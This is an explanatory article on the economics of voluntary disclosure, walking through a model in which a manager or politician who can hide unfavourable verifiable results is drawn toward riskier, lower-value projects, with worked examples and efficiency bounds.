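# How the prospect of showing or hiding verifiable results distorts an agent's choices

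## What does it mean to choose an action knowing that its result can be shown or hidden?

Voluntary disclosure is the release of information by someone who could have withheld it. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly by asking what a seller or manager will reveal about a fact they can't change, such as the quality of a product already on the shelf. A smaller body of work examines whether people choose different actions when they know they may later be able to show or hide the result.

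The leading example in *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) is a manager who chooses a project for her firm. Investors do not see which project she has chosen. She may later learn how the project is going, and if she does, she can publish the news or keep quiet. Investors estimate the firm's profits from whatever she publishes, and their estimate sets the share price. The true profits come in afterwards. The manager cares about both the interim share price and the final profit.

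A manager who cares about both the interim share price and the final profit may be acting in the owners' interest. A typical stockholder may suddenly need cash and have to sell at the interim price; otherwise the stockholder holds the share until the profits arrive. A manager who maximises that stockholder's expected gain will therefore give weight to both. So any distortion in the model does not come from the textbook conflict between managers and owners.

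An incumbent politician faces the same problem when she picks a policy whose results voters will see only after the next election. During the campaign she can release news of its progress, and her chance of re-election rises with the benefit voters expect from the policy.

### The three stages

In the general model, the manager or politician is the agent, and the market or voter is the observer. Events happen in three stages.

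First, the agent chooses a project from a finite list. Each project is a lottery that yields a non-negative outcome x with known probabilities. The observer knows the list but does not see which project the agent chose.

Second, the agent may receive evidence of the outcome. This happens with probability q1, the evidence probability, and in the basic model q1 is the same for every project and every outcome. The evidence proves the exact value of x. The agent can show it or withhold it, but cannot forge it or show only part of it. An agent without evidence has nothing to show, and cannot prove that it has nothing. (The full model adds a challenger who may also hold evidence and wants the observer to think badly of the project; until that case comes up, only the agent can disclose.)

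Third, the observer forms a belief b, the outcome it expects given everything it has seen. If the agent has shown proof of x, b = x. If the agent has shown nothing, b equals some value x̂, called the silence belief.

The true outcome then comes to light, and the agent receives

αx + (1−α)b,

where α, the outcome weight, lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1/4, a true outcome of 8 and a belief of 12, the agent gets 2 + 9 = 11. An agent with α = 1 cares only about how things really turn out, and an agent with α = 0 only about how they look in the interim. The straight-line form is a substantive assumption. Ben-Porath and colleagues expect similar forces with curved payoffs, but curvature would bring in further trade-offs of its own.

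Other economists had already studied people who distort their work to look good. In models of career concerns, an employee chooses her actions while considering what others will infer about her ability from the results. She can influence what others learn only through the work itself, whereas the agent in *Disclosure and Choice* also decides afterwards whether to release the news. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyses a different problem, in which a seller chooses how to test an asset whose quality is already fixed, while the agent's choice of project changes the outcome itself.

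### What counts as an equilibrium

The observer's belief depends on what it thinks the agent is doing, and the agent's best choice depends on what the observer will believe. The model therefore solves for both together, using a standard concept called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each party acts in its own interest at every point, given its beliefs. Those beliefs must follow by the rules of probability from the strategies the parties use, at least in situations that those strategies can produce.

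The phrase "at every point" excludes some odd cases. In one from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a buyer plans to ignore everything a salesman reports, and the salesman makes only empty reports. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium, the more basic notion. But if the salesman did provide precise, checkable information, the buyer would be foolish to ignore it. Milgrom rules this case out with a concept close to perfect Bayesian equilibrium that requires the buyer to interpret any report and act on that interpretation.

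Applied to hidden projects, the definition has two consequences that pull against each other. If the agent secretly switches to a project that the observer does not expect, the silence belief stays where it was, since the observer has seen nothing of the switch. So the agent can always consider a deviation while holding x̂ fixed. In equilibrium, however, the observer expects what the agent in fact does. Its belief may be too high in one case and too low in another, but averaged over all the cases it equals the average outcome of the project. Writing E_F(x) for the expected outcome of project F, an agent that chooses F in equilibrium gets

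αE_F(x) + (1−α)E_F(x) = E_F(x).

The agent thus gains nothing on average from showing or hiding results selectively. Its equilibrium payoff is the mean outcome of the project it picks, so it would do best if it could commit to the project with the highest mean, which Ben-Porath and colleagues call the first-best project.

### Unravelling

Whether an agent can make itself look better by hiding a result depends on what the observer infers when no result is shown. The earliest models of disclosure implied that the agent cannot.

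Suppose a project has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 3 and 12, and, for now, that everyone knows the agent holds evidence of the outcome. If agents stayed silent whatever the outcome, the observer would expect the average, 5. An agent with proof of 12 would then do better to show it. Once the observer realizes this, silence can only mean 0 or 3, so the observer expects 1.5 from a silent agent. Now an agent with proof of 3 also prefers to show it. Only an agent with 0 is left, so the observer takes silence to mean 0. Economists call this argument unravelling because the silent group loses its best remaining result at each step.

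Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument about a monopolist who knows a product's quality and may say anything true about it, however vague. In his example, a seller offers boxes of apples. If a box is labeled "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

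The proof behind the example relies on the seller always being able to state the exact quality and receive the price it deserves. Whatever the seller chooses to say must therefore earn at least that much. If sellers of two different qualities made the same vague statement, buyers would pay a price between the two values, and the better seller would earn less than by stating the exact quality. So sellers of different qualities cannot make the same statement. Grossman stressed that buyers can reason this way without any past experience of the seller, because they only need to ask who would gain by saying so little.

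Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. In every equilibrium, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer, and the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld.

If unravelling held in the project model, an agent known to hold evidence would end up revealing it whatever it was. With no discretion over disclosure left to exploit, the agent would choose the project with the highest mean. But Milgrom noted that the argument relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can in effect check the salesman's claim "I have reported everything I know" and so can tell when he is hiding something. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption by letting the number of facts the salesman knows vary at random, in a way the buyer could not verify, but he did not develop the idea.

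### How doubt about the evidence stops the unravelling

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no forecast at all. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this account, and Ben-Porath and colleagues used it for the second stage of their model.

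Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with outcomes 0, 3 and 12, holds evidence with probability one half. There are then six equally likely cases, since each outcome can occur with or without evidence. If the agent shows 12 when it can and hides 0 and 3, it is silent in five of the six cases, the three without evidence and the two in which it hides a result. The average outcome over those five is (0 + 3 + 12 + 0 + 3)/5 = 3.6. An agent with proof of 3 is better off silent, because the observer will credit it with 3.6. The unravelling stops after one step because some agents without evidence have an outcome of 12, which raises the average for all silent agents.

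The general rule follows from comparing two payoffs. Suppose the agent holds proof of x. If it shows the proof, the belief is x and the agent receives αx + (1−α)x = x. If it withholds the proof, it receives αx + (1−α)x̂. The difference is

(1−α)(x − x̂),

so an agent that cares at all about the observer's belief shows x when x is above x̂ and hides it when x is below. At x = x̂ the choice makes no difference, even to the observer's reasoning, because adding a number equal to the average leaves the average unchanged. Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore let the agent show in that case, and the rule becomes: show x when x ≥ x̂.

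The cutoff and the silence belief are the same number, and each depends on the other. The averaging property of equilibrium beliefs settles what the number is. If the observer expects project F, then

E_F(x) = (1−q1)x̂ + q1E_F max{x, x̂}.

The first term on the right covers the agent without evidence, whose outcome the observer estimates at x̂. The second covers the agent with evidence, who gets the larger of the true outcome and x̂. As long as q1 is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily with x̂. It is no greater than the mean, E_F(x), when x̂ is zero and no smaller when x̂ equals the mean, so exactly one value of x̂ solves the equation. That value never exceeds the mean, so silence never raises the observer's estimate of the outcome.

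In the three-outcome example, the silence belief falls as q1, the probability that the agent has evidence, rises. It is 5, the plain average of the outcomes, when the agent never has evidence (q1 = 0), and 3.6 at q1 = 0.5. Once q1 passes two thirds, the belief drops below 3 and the agent begins to show the middle outcome too. The belief is 1.25 at q1 = 0.9 and reaches 0 when the agent always has evidence (q1 = 1), which is the unravelling result again.

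The same reasoning applies to Jung and Kwon's observation about how investors can catch a manager who has been hiding something. Suppose that an agent with proof of 3 has kept quiet, and the observer then learns from another source that the outcome is not 12. The silence belief falls to 1, so the agent now wants to show the 3. Bad news from outside has led the agent to disclose that things are not as bad as the observer feared. If the evidence is old, the disclosure also reveals that the agent had chosen to stay silent.

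### The benchmark

To tell whether the power to withhold distorts the choice of project, we need to know what the agent would choose without that power. Suppose that the observer sees the outcome at the second stage with probability q, and that no one, including the agent, can influence whether this happens. A rule that compels the agent to publish any evidence it holds would have this effect. Disclosure is then non-selective, meaning that a bad outcome is as likely to be revealed as a good one.

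If the agent chooses project F, its expected payoff is

αE_F(x) + (1−α)[qE_F(x) + (1−q)x̂].

Collecting terms gives

[α + (1−α)q]E_F(x) + (1−α)(1−q)x̂.

Because the observer does not see the choice, the last term is the same whichever project the agent picks. Only the first term varies, and it rises with the project's mean whenever α + (1−α)q is positive, so the agent picks a first-best project.

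The one exception is when α = q = 0. The agent then cares only about the observer's belief, and the observer never learns anything, so the agent's payoff is x̂ whichever project it chooses. Any project can therefore be an equilibrium choice, including the worst.

An example shows why caring about appearances does no harm in the benchmark. Let α = 0, so that the agent cares only about appearances, and let q = 1/2. The agent chooses between a sure outcome of 6 and the lottery over 0, 3 and 12, whose mean is 5. If the observer expects the sure project, x̂ is 6. If the agent then secretly switches to the lottery, the observer's belief stays at 6 half the time and becomes the lottery's actual outcome the other half, so it averages 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. This is less than 6, so the agent stays with the sure project, which is also the better one.

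Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the benchmark also holds when some projects are more likely than others to be revealed, as long as the chance of revelation does not depend on the project's outcome. Suppose the agent randomised between a project with a low mean and one with a high mean. The silence belief would be an average of the two means, so revelation would on average lower the observer's belief under the first project and raise it under the second. The true outcome would also be lower on average under the first, so the agent would not be indifferent between them and would not randomise. Every project the agent chooses must therefore have the same mean, which is also the silence belief. By the same reasoning, the agent would gain by switching to any project with a higher mean. As before, the exception is an agent with α = 0, who gains nothing from a better project that can never be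 revealed.

Selective disclosure changes one term in the agent's payoff, from qE_F(x) in the benchmark to q1E_F max{x, x̂}. At the interim stage, any outcome below x̂ now counts as x̂, so the agent's choice between projects no longer depends only on their means. This can lead the agent to take excessive risks.

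## Why does being able to hide bad results lead an agent to take worse gambles?

Ben-Porath and colleagues introduce the effect with two projects. Project G yields 4 for certain. Project F yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its mean is 3. The agent cares only about the observer's belief (α = 0) and has evidence with probability q1, which is strictly between 0 and 1. G is the first-best project, and an agent that chose it in equilibrium would receive 4.

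Suppose the observer does expect G. It then takes silence to mean only that the agent has no evidence, so x̂ is 4. If the agent secretly switches to F, it can hide a 0 and leave the observer believing 4, or show a 6 and raise the belief to 6. Its expected payoff is

(1−q1)·4 + q1(½·4 + ½·6) = 4 + q1,

which is more than 4 however small q1 is. The agent would therefore switch, and choosing G cannot be an equilibrium.

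Now suppose the observer expects F. Silence may now conceal a 0, so the observer marks it down. Since the observer's beliefs must average out to the project's mean,

3 = (1−q1)x̂ + q1(½x̂ + 3), which gives x̂ = 6(1−q1)/(2−q1).

The agent does not gain by secretly switching to G if x̂ is at least 2, which holds when q1 is at most ½. Without evidence it gets x̂ either way, so only the case with evidence matters. In that case, it gets ½x̂ + 3 on average from F and 4 from G. No other equilibrium exists in that range of q1, because an observer who thought the agent might have chosen G would form a higher estimate x̂ after silence, making F even more attractive.

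When q1 is above ½, the observer's belief after seeing no evidence is so low that F stops being an equilibrium. With q1 = 0.75, an observer who expects F believes 1.2 when it sees nothing. An agent that stays with F gets 3 on average, while one that switches to G gets 0.25·1.2 + 0.75·4 = 3.3. G is not an equilibrium either, so the agent must randomise, choosing F with some probability σ. It will do so only if both projects give it the same average payoff, which requires ½x̂ + 3 = 4, or x̂ = 2. Its average payoff is then 2 without evidence and 4 with it, or 2 + 2q1 overall. This must equal the average outcome of the projects it chooses, 3σ + 4(1−σ) = 4 − σ, so σ = 2 − 2q1.

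| Evidence probability q1 | Silence belief x̂ | Probability of choosing F | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.84 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2.57 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

An agent with a 10% chance of holding evidence is certain to pick the worse project because α, the weight it puts on the true outcome, is zero. Without evidence, its payoff is x̂ whichever project it chose, so its choice depends only on the 10% of cases in which it has evidence. Suppose instead that α is positive and the observer expects G. If the agent switches to F, the true outcome falls by 1 on average, which lowers its payoff by α, while the observer's belief rises by q1 on average, which raises its payoff by (1−α)q1. G is therefore an equilibrium once α is at least q1/(1+q1), which is about 9% when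 q1 is 0.1 and a third when q1 is 0.5.

### Why the agent favours spread

In the general model, the parts of the agent's payoff that depend on its choice of project add up to the expected value of

αx + (1−α)q1·max{x, x̂}.

The agent's payoff, as a function of the outcome x, is two straight lines joined at x̂. Below x̂, an extra unit of outcome adds only α to the payoff, because the agent will hide the result anyway. Above x̂, an extra unit adds α + (1−α)q1. The slope is steeper above x̂, so the payoff is convex and the agent likes risk. A gain above x̂ raises the payoff by more than an equal loss below x̂ lowers it.

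The payoff resembles that of a stock option, whose holder gains as the price rises above a set level but loses nothing more as it falls further below that level. Accounting researchers had noticed this convexity in Dye's model of disclosure, but as far as Ben-Porath and colleagues knew, nobody had concluded that it would push a firm towards riskier projects.

To turn this into a theorem we need a way to compare the risk of two projects. Write F(t) for the probability that project F yields t or less, and let

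S_F(z) = ∫₀ᶻ F(t) dt.

This area is the average amount by which the outcome falls short of z, counting outcomes above z as no shortfall. If an outcome x is below z, its shortfall is the length of the stretch from x to z. A point t below z lies in that stretch whenever x is t or less, which happens with probability F(t). Integrating F(t) from 0 to z therefore gives the average shortfall.

F is riskier than G if the two have the same mean and S_F(z) is at least as large as S_G(z) for every z. In other words, G second-order stochastically dominates F, and the two projects have equal means. Every risk-averse person weakly prefers G, and every risk-loving person weakly prefers F.

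The agent's payoff consists of straight segments, so the agent can be indifferent between a riskier project and a safer one. Suppose x̂ is 3 and two projects are identical, except that where one yields 8, the other yields 7 or 9 with equal chance. An agent with evidence would show any of these results, so it gains nothing from the extra spread and would choose the safer project if that project were made slightly better. Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore use a stricter comparison. F is strongly riskier than G if the means are equal and S_F(z) is strictly larger than S_G(z) for every z between the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

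Their Theorem 1 then needs three conditions:

- The agent cares at least somewhat about the observer's belief (α < 1).
- It sometimes has evidence and sometimes does not (0 < q1 < 1).
- All feasible projects have the same lowest and the same highest possible outcome, and these two differ.

Under these conditions, if F is strongly riskier than G and both are available, the agent does not choose G in any equilibrium, even as part of a random mix. The theorem covers the case where no challenger can disclose.

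The proof starts from what hiding does for the agent. An agent with evidence replaces every outcome below x̂ by x̂, so hiding adds exactly the shortfall below x̂. On average,

E_F max{x, x̂} = E_F(x) + S_F(x̂).

Substituting this into the agent's payoff from project F gives

[α + (1−α)q1]E_F(x) + (1−α)q1·S_F(x̂) + (1−α)(1−q1)x̂.

An agent without discretion would face only the first and last terms. Discretion adds the middle term, which rewards the agent for choosing a project whose result often falls far below x̂.

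Suppose that, contrary to the theorem, the agent chooses G with positive probability in some equilibrium. Then G must give the agent at least as high a payoff as F at the equilibrium value of x̂. The means are equal and the last term is the same for both, so S_G(x̂) must be at least S_F(x̂). But F is strongly riskier, so this is impossible if x̂ lies strictly between the lowest and highest outcomes.

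To complete the proof, we show that x̂ lies strictly between the lowest and highest outcomes. If x̂ were the lowest outcome, an agent with evidence would always show it. Only agents without evidence would then be silent, and their average outcome is above the lowest. x̂ also can't be the highest outcome, because it never exceeds the average.

Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the result also holds if, unlike in Dye's model, the agent always has evidence but must pay to disclose it, as long as the cost is small enough. Verrecchia published a model of this kind in 1983.

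### How much expected value the agent will give up

Theorem 1 compares projects with the same mean, so by itself it does not show that the agent wastes anything. In the test-design problem of DeMarzo and colleagues, for example, every test leaves the asset's expected value the same, so preferring more spread does not reduce output. But if the agent strictly prefers F to G when their means are equal, it will still choose F when G's mean is slightly higher, and that choice wastes expected output.

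The payoff formula gives the size of the sacrifice. Suppose the observer expects F. The agent will stick with F as long as G's mean is higher by no more than

(1−α)q1 / [α + (1−α)q1] × [S_F(x̂) − S_G(x̂)].

Suppose projects F and G have outcomes between 0 and 12. F yields 0 or 12 with equal chance. G yields 6 with probability 0.8, and 0 or 12 with probability 0.1 each. Both have mean 6, and F is strongly riskier. With q1 = ½, an observer who expects F estimates the outcome at 4 when it sees no result. The average shortfall below 4 is 2 under F and 0.4 under G, a difference of 1.6. An agent with α = 0 would therefore stay with F even if G's middle outcome rose from 6 to 8, which would raise G's mean to 7.6. With α = ½, the fraction in the formula is one third, and the agent would give up about 0.53 in mean outcome to stay with F.

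Ben-Porath and colleagues consider the extreme case where α = 0 and G always yields a fixed amount x*. Choosing G for certain is an equilibrium only if no other feasible project has any chance of an outcome above x*. As in the first example, an observer who expects G believes the outcome is x* when shown nothing, so a gamble cannot lower the belief below x*, but a lucky outcome can raise it.

A certain 4 is not a stable choice even against a lottery that yields 5 once in a thousand times and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 0.005. Yet the agent loses very little, because if the observer expected the lottery, it would think very badly of silence, and the agent would switch back to the project whose 4 it could show. With q1 = ½, the agent in equilibrium picks the lottery only about once in 8,000 times, and its payoff is within a thousandth of 4. The agent may therefore sometimes choose a very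 bad project over a good one, but its total loss has a limit.

### Who bears the loss

The agent deviates from G because it hopes to look better than it is, but in equilibrium the observer's belief is correct on average. In the first example, with q1 = ½ and the agent choosing F, the agent shows a 6 a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it shows nothing, and the observer believes the result is worth 2 on average. The observer's belief therefore averages ¼·6 + ¾·2 = 3, which is the mean of F. If the agent could commit to G, or let the observer watch it choose, that average would be 4.

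A promise to choose G would not help, because the observer cannot check it and an agent that was believed would gain by breaking it. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that the agent is worse off now because it will be free to act later without being observed.

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an entrepreneur who may have to sell part of a project to a venture capitalist before finishing it. The venture capitalist expects her to take a worse gamble and pays less accordingly, so on average he gets what he pays for. The entrepreneur bears the loss, because the project is worth less than the one she could have run.

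The agent's gamble can still hurt the observer. The model does not specify the observer's payoff, because the equilibrium does not depend on it. An investor who pays a fair price for a poor project loses nothing, but a voter is worse off when the incumbent picks a gamble over a better policy, even if the voter estimates the result correctly. An observer who is not suspicious enough when the agent discloses nothing would also overestimate the outcome.

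### How the problem differs from other conflicts over incentives

The distortion closely resembles the risk-shifting problem that Jensen and Meckling described in 1976, which Ben-Porath and colleagues cite as a comparison. The owners of an indebted firm gain if a gamble succeeds, while the lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. This makes the owners' payoff convex, so they like risk. Lenders foresee this and charge for it, so the owners pay for the temptation and would be better off without it. The agent's payoff in the disclosure model has the same shape because the agent can hide a failure for a while. The distortion does not depend on debt or on the textbook conflict between managers and owners.

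*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models the career concerns of a manager whose output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. The market infers her ability from her output and sets her future wage accordingly. She works harder to look more able, but the market isn't fooled because it expects this effort and subtracts it. She still has to work that hard, since the market would take lower output as a sign of low ability.

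This desire to impress can do some good. In Holmström's model, the market pays the manager in advance, so she would have no reason to work without a reputation to build. If her ability keeps changing and she values future pay as much as present pay, she works exactly the efficient amount. In the basic project model, the agent doesn't choose how hard to work, so its desire to impress can lower its payoff but never raise it. The two theories may also make different predictions about risk. Holmström remarked that firms more often think their managers, especially the younger ones, are too cautious.

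Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied similar reasoning to managers who raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for example by cutting customer service or charging prices high enough to lose the firm market share. Investors see the earnings but not the borrowing, and they use current earnings to forecast later ones. If they expected no borrowing, a manager could raise the share price by borrowing in secret. Investors therefore expect some borrowing and discount the earnings for it. A manager who did not borrow would then make the firm look weaker than it is.

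The effect in Stein's model can be large. Suppose investors require a return of 10% and give current earnings a weight of one half when they forecast future earnings. A manager who plans to sell just 1% of her shares at the current price will then reject any project that returns less than about 16.7%. Managers who care about the share price behave this way in the model even though an efficient market sees through it. Stein called it a fallacy to argue, as some economists had, that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying". He compared the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if managers did not inflate earnings and investors did not discount them, but each manager would then have a reason to cheat.

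An agent would still gamble in front of an observer who allows for the gamble. The observer is already skeptical when the agent shows no result, and the agent cannot reduce that skepticism by behaving well in secret.

A rule that forced everyone to publish what they know would restore the first-best choice in the project model, because the agent cannot inflate an outcome that its evidence proves. The rule would not help in the models of Holmström and Stein, where output or earnings are already public and the manager distorts that public number.

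### When the evidence is noisy

So far the evidence has proved the outcome exactly, but real evidence usually contains some error, such as a faulty measurement or an audit that missed something. Ben-Porath and colleagues show with a second example that even a tiny error can matter. The safe project yields 2 for certain, and the gamble yields 0 or 3 with equal chance. With exact evidence and a small enough α, choosing the safe project is never an equilibrium, for the same reason as before.

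Now suppose the evidence is a reading that is nearly always right but can take any possible value whatever the true outcome. An observer who expects the safe project is certain that the outcome is 2. If the agent switches to the gamble, gets a 3 and shows a reading of 3, the observer concludes that the reading is wrong and still believes the outcome is 2. The agent gains nothing by switching, so the safe project is an equilibrium after all, however rare errors are.

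This does not guarantee that the agent will choose the safe project. If the observer expects the gamble instead, they are certain that the outcome is 0 or 3, so they treat a reading of 2 as an error. If the reading is equally likely to err in either direction, the observer will estimate the outcome at 1.5. An agent that secretly switched to the safe project therefore could not get full credit for its outcome of 2. With small errors of this kind and α = 0, the gamble is also an equilibrium, even for values of q1 above ½ where exact evidence would rule it out.

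Both results rely on an observer who is certain that some outcomes cannot occur. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if all projects have the same set of possible outcomes. The observer then initially gives every outcome some chance, so a precise enough reading will persuade the observer. As errors become rarer, the equilibria approach those with exact evidence.

For example, suppose the nearly safe project yields 2 with probability 0.98, and 0 or 3 with probability 0.01 each. The observer expects the agent to choose this project and sees a reading of 3. When a reading is wrong, it is equally likely to show either of the other two values. If readings are right 98% of the time, a true 3 and a misread 2 are about equally plausible, so the observer estimates the yield at 2.49. If readings are right 99.8% of the time, the estimate is 2.91.

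Even the less accurate readings tempt the agent to gamble. With q1 = ½ and α = 0, an agent that chooses the nearly safe project gets 1.99 on average. The gamble can yield 0, 2 or 3 if we add a negligible chance of a 2, and secretly switching to it would raise the agent's average payoff to about 2.10. So noise stops protecting a safe project once the project has even a small chance of turning out differently. Few real projects have only one possible result, so the original conclusion should hold for most of them if the evidence is good.

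A similar dispute arose over games in which one player moves first and gains because its rival sees the move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the rival sees removes the advantage. A rival who is certain of the first move has no reason to respond to a noisy report of it. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on assuming that players do not randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome without noise. If the first player randomises, the rival is no longer certain of the move, so the report can still affect the rival's choice.

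Some kinds of noise don't change the agent's taste for risk. Suppose the evidence correctly shows the project's value at an interim stage, and later luck, which is independent of everything else and averages zero, raises or lowers the final outcome. An observer who sees a value of x still estimates the final outcome as x. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that their analysis still holds in this case, so the agent can favor risk even when the evidence doesn't settle the final result, as long as the observer takes the evidence at face value.

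## How much value can be lost?

When the agent could choose a certain 4, it lost almost nothing if the alternative was a lottery with a mean of 0.005, but it could lose a quarter of its payoff if the alternative was an even chance of 0 or 6. Ben-Porath and colleagues calculated how large the loss can get across all possible lists of projects.

Let U be the agent's payoff in some equilibrium, and let U_FB be the mean of the first-best project. For given values of α and q1, the worst-case ratio R is the largest number for which

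U ≥ R × U_FB

holds in every equilibrium and for every list of projects. If R is 0.6, the agent always keeps at least 60% of what the first-best project would have earned, and for some lists of projects it keeps hardly more than that. R is essentially the inverse of the "price of anarchy", a term that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou coined in 1999 for a comparison between a game's worst equilibrium and the best outcome available.

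Theorem 2 gives the value of R when only the agent can disclose:

R = [α + (1−α)q1] / [α + (1−α)q1(2−q1)].

The formula covers every case except α = q1 = 0, where any project can be an equilibrium choice and R is 0.

| Outcome weight α | q1 = 0.01 | q1 = 0.1 | q1 = 1/3 | q1 = 0.5 | q1 = 0.75 | q1 = 0.9 | Lowest R for any q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | nears 0.50 as q1 nears 0 |
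| 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.60, at q1 = 1/6 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.75, at q1 = 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85, at q1 = 0.41 |

For any positive α, the lowest value of R is (1+√α)/2, which occurs at q1 = √α/(1+√α). Because of the square root, even a small weight on the true outcome has a relatively large effect on this minimum. An agent that gives the true outcome a weight of 1% keeps at least 55% of the first-best payoff, and a weight of 4% raises this to 60%. Further gains require larger increases in weight, and a guarantee of 90% requires a weight of 64%.

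In the manager example, α is the chance that the typical stockholder can hold the share until the profits arrive. If that chance is 25%, the manager will deliver at least 75% of the best expected profit, however often she has news to release.

### Why the agent keeps at least half

The proof is short when α = 0 and the agent does not randomise. Suppose q1 is positive and the agent chooses F in equilibrium, and let G be a first-best project. Without evidence, the agent gets x̂ whichever project it chose. So F can be its best choice only if F does at least as well as G when the agent has evidence:

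E_F max{x, x̂} ≥ E_G max{x, x̂}.

The left-hand side has an upper limit. Neither x nor x̂ is negative, so the larger of the two can't exceed their sum, and

E_F(x) + x̂ ≥ E_F max{x, x̂}.

The right-hand side has a lower limit, because the larger of x and x̂ is at least x:

E_G max{x, x̂} ≥ E_G(x).

Putting the three lines together gives

E_F(x) + x̂ ≥ E_G(x).

Finally, non-disclosure never raises the observer's expectation of x in equilibrium, so x̂ is at most E_F(x). It follows that 2E_F(x) ≥ E_G(x). The agent's payoff, E_F(x), is therefore at least half of the first-best payoff.

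In an earlier draft, Ben-Porath and colleagues extended this argument to an agent that randomises. They took F to be the project with the lowest mean among those the agent sometimes chooses. Both E_F(x) and x̂ are then no larger than the agent's average payoff U, so 2U is at least E_G(x).

### A case that comes close to one half

For the agent to lose nearly half, each inequality in the proof must be close to an equality. The sum x + x̂ is close to the larger of the two only if x is nearly always 0 and otherwise very large. G should never fall below x̂, which holds if its outcome is certain and high enough. The value of x̂ is close to the mean of F only if the agent rarely has evidence, so the observer has little reason to suspect a silent agent.

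Ben-Porath and colleagues built such a case. Project F is a long shot that yields 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 for any p. Project G always yields x*, which is greater than 1. The agent cares only about the observer's belief.

If the observer expects F, the averaging property of beliefs requires

(1−q1)x̂ + q1[(1−p)x̂ + 1] = 1, which gives x̂ = (1−q1)/(1−q1p).

An agent with evidence gets (1−p)x̂ + 1 on average from F and x* from G. It therefore stays with F as long as

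x* ≤ (2−q1−p)/(1−q1p).

As p and q1 both shrink towards 0, the right-hand side approaches 2. The agent will then pass up a certain outcome of almost 2 for a long shot with an expected value of 1.

Suppose p and q1 are both 0.01, so the long shot yields 100 one time in a hundred, and the agent has proof of the outcome equally often. After silence, the observer believes the outcome is worth 0.99. An agent with evidence of the long shot's outcome almost always has a 0, which it hides to get 0.99. These hidden 0s contribute about 0.98 to its average, and the occasional 100 it can show contributes 1, for a total of 1.9802. The agent would therefore not give up the long shot for a certain outcome of 1.98.

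The agent can't avoid this loss by coordinating with the observer on a better equilibrium, because none exists. The reason is the same as in the choice between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6.

Much of the loss appears even when the odds are moderate. With q1 = 0.1, suppose an agent chooses a gamble that succeeds half the time over the best sure project it would still pass up. The agent then keeps 68% of the first-best payoff. That share falls to 55% if the gamble succeeds one time in ten and to 53% if it succeeds one time in a hundred. It approaches about 52.6% as the chance of success goes to zero.

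### The bound when the agent also cares about the true outcome

A slightly sharper version of the same argument gives the full formula. Write w for α + (1−α)q1. This is the weight on the project's mean in the payoff formula from the proof of Theorem 1, which also rewarded the agent for S_F(x̂), the average amount by which the outcome falls short of x̂. If the agent chooses F in equilibrium and G is a first-best project, then

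w·E_G(x) + (1−α)q1·S_G(x̂) ≤ w·E_F(x) + (1−α)q1·S_F(x̂).

The shortfall S_G(x̂) cannot be negative, so the inequality still holds without it. To limit S_F(x̂), start from the averaging property, which we can rewrite as

(1−q1)E_F(x) = (1−q1)x̂ + q1·S_F(x̂).

Since no outcome is below 0, none can fall short of x̂ by more than x̂, so x̂ is at least S_F(x̂). Replacing x̂ by S_F(x̂) on the right gives

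(1−q1)E_F(x) ≥ S_F(x̂).

The value of hiding results therefore can't exceed a fraction 1−q1 of the project's mean. Substituting this limit into the first inequality gives

w·E_G(x) ≤ [w + (1−α)q1(1−q1)]·E_F(x).

Dividing through gives another way to write the worst-case ratio:

R = w / [w + (1−α)q1(1−q1)].

For an agent that randomises, Ben-Porath and colleagues apply a similar argument to one of its projects whose mean is no higher than the agent's average payoff. They also show that the bound is tight, again using a long shot and a sure project.

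For example, R is 0.75 when α = 1/4 and q1 = 1/3. Suppose the long shot has a mean of 3 and the sure project yields 4. With very long odds, an observer who expects the agent to choose the long shot believes x̂ = 2 after silence. The agent's payoff puts a weight of 1/4 on the true outcome x, 1/4 on the larger of x and x̂, and 1/2 on x̂. The last part is the same for both projects. The other two parts total ¼·3 + ¼·(3+2) = 2 for the long shot and ¼·4 + ¼·4 = 2 for the sure project. If the sure project yields slightly less than 4, the agent prefers the long shot.

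The same agent would not stay with an even chance of 0 or 6, which also has a mean of 3. The observer would expect an outcome of 2.4 if the agent stayed silent, but the agent would have a failure to hide only half the time. Its payoff, counting the same parts, would be 1.8. An agent that puts some weight on the true outcome accepts the same loss in mean only when the gamble has a lower chance of success.

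### Why the worst case is at a middling chance of evidence

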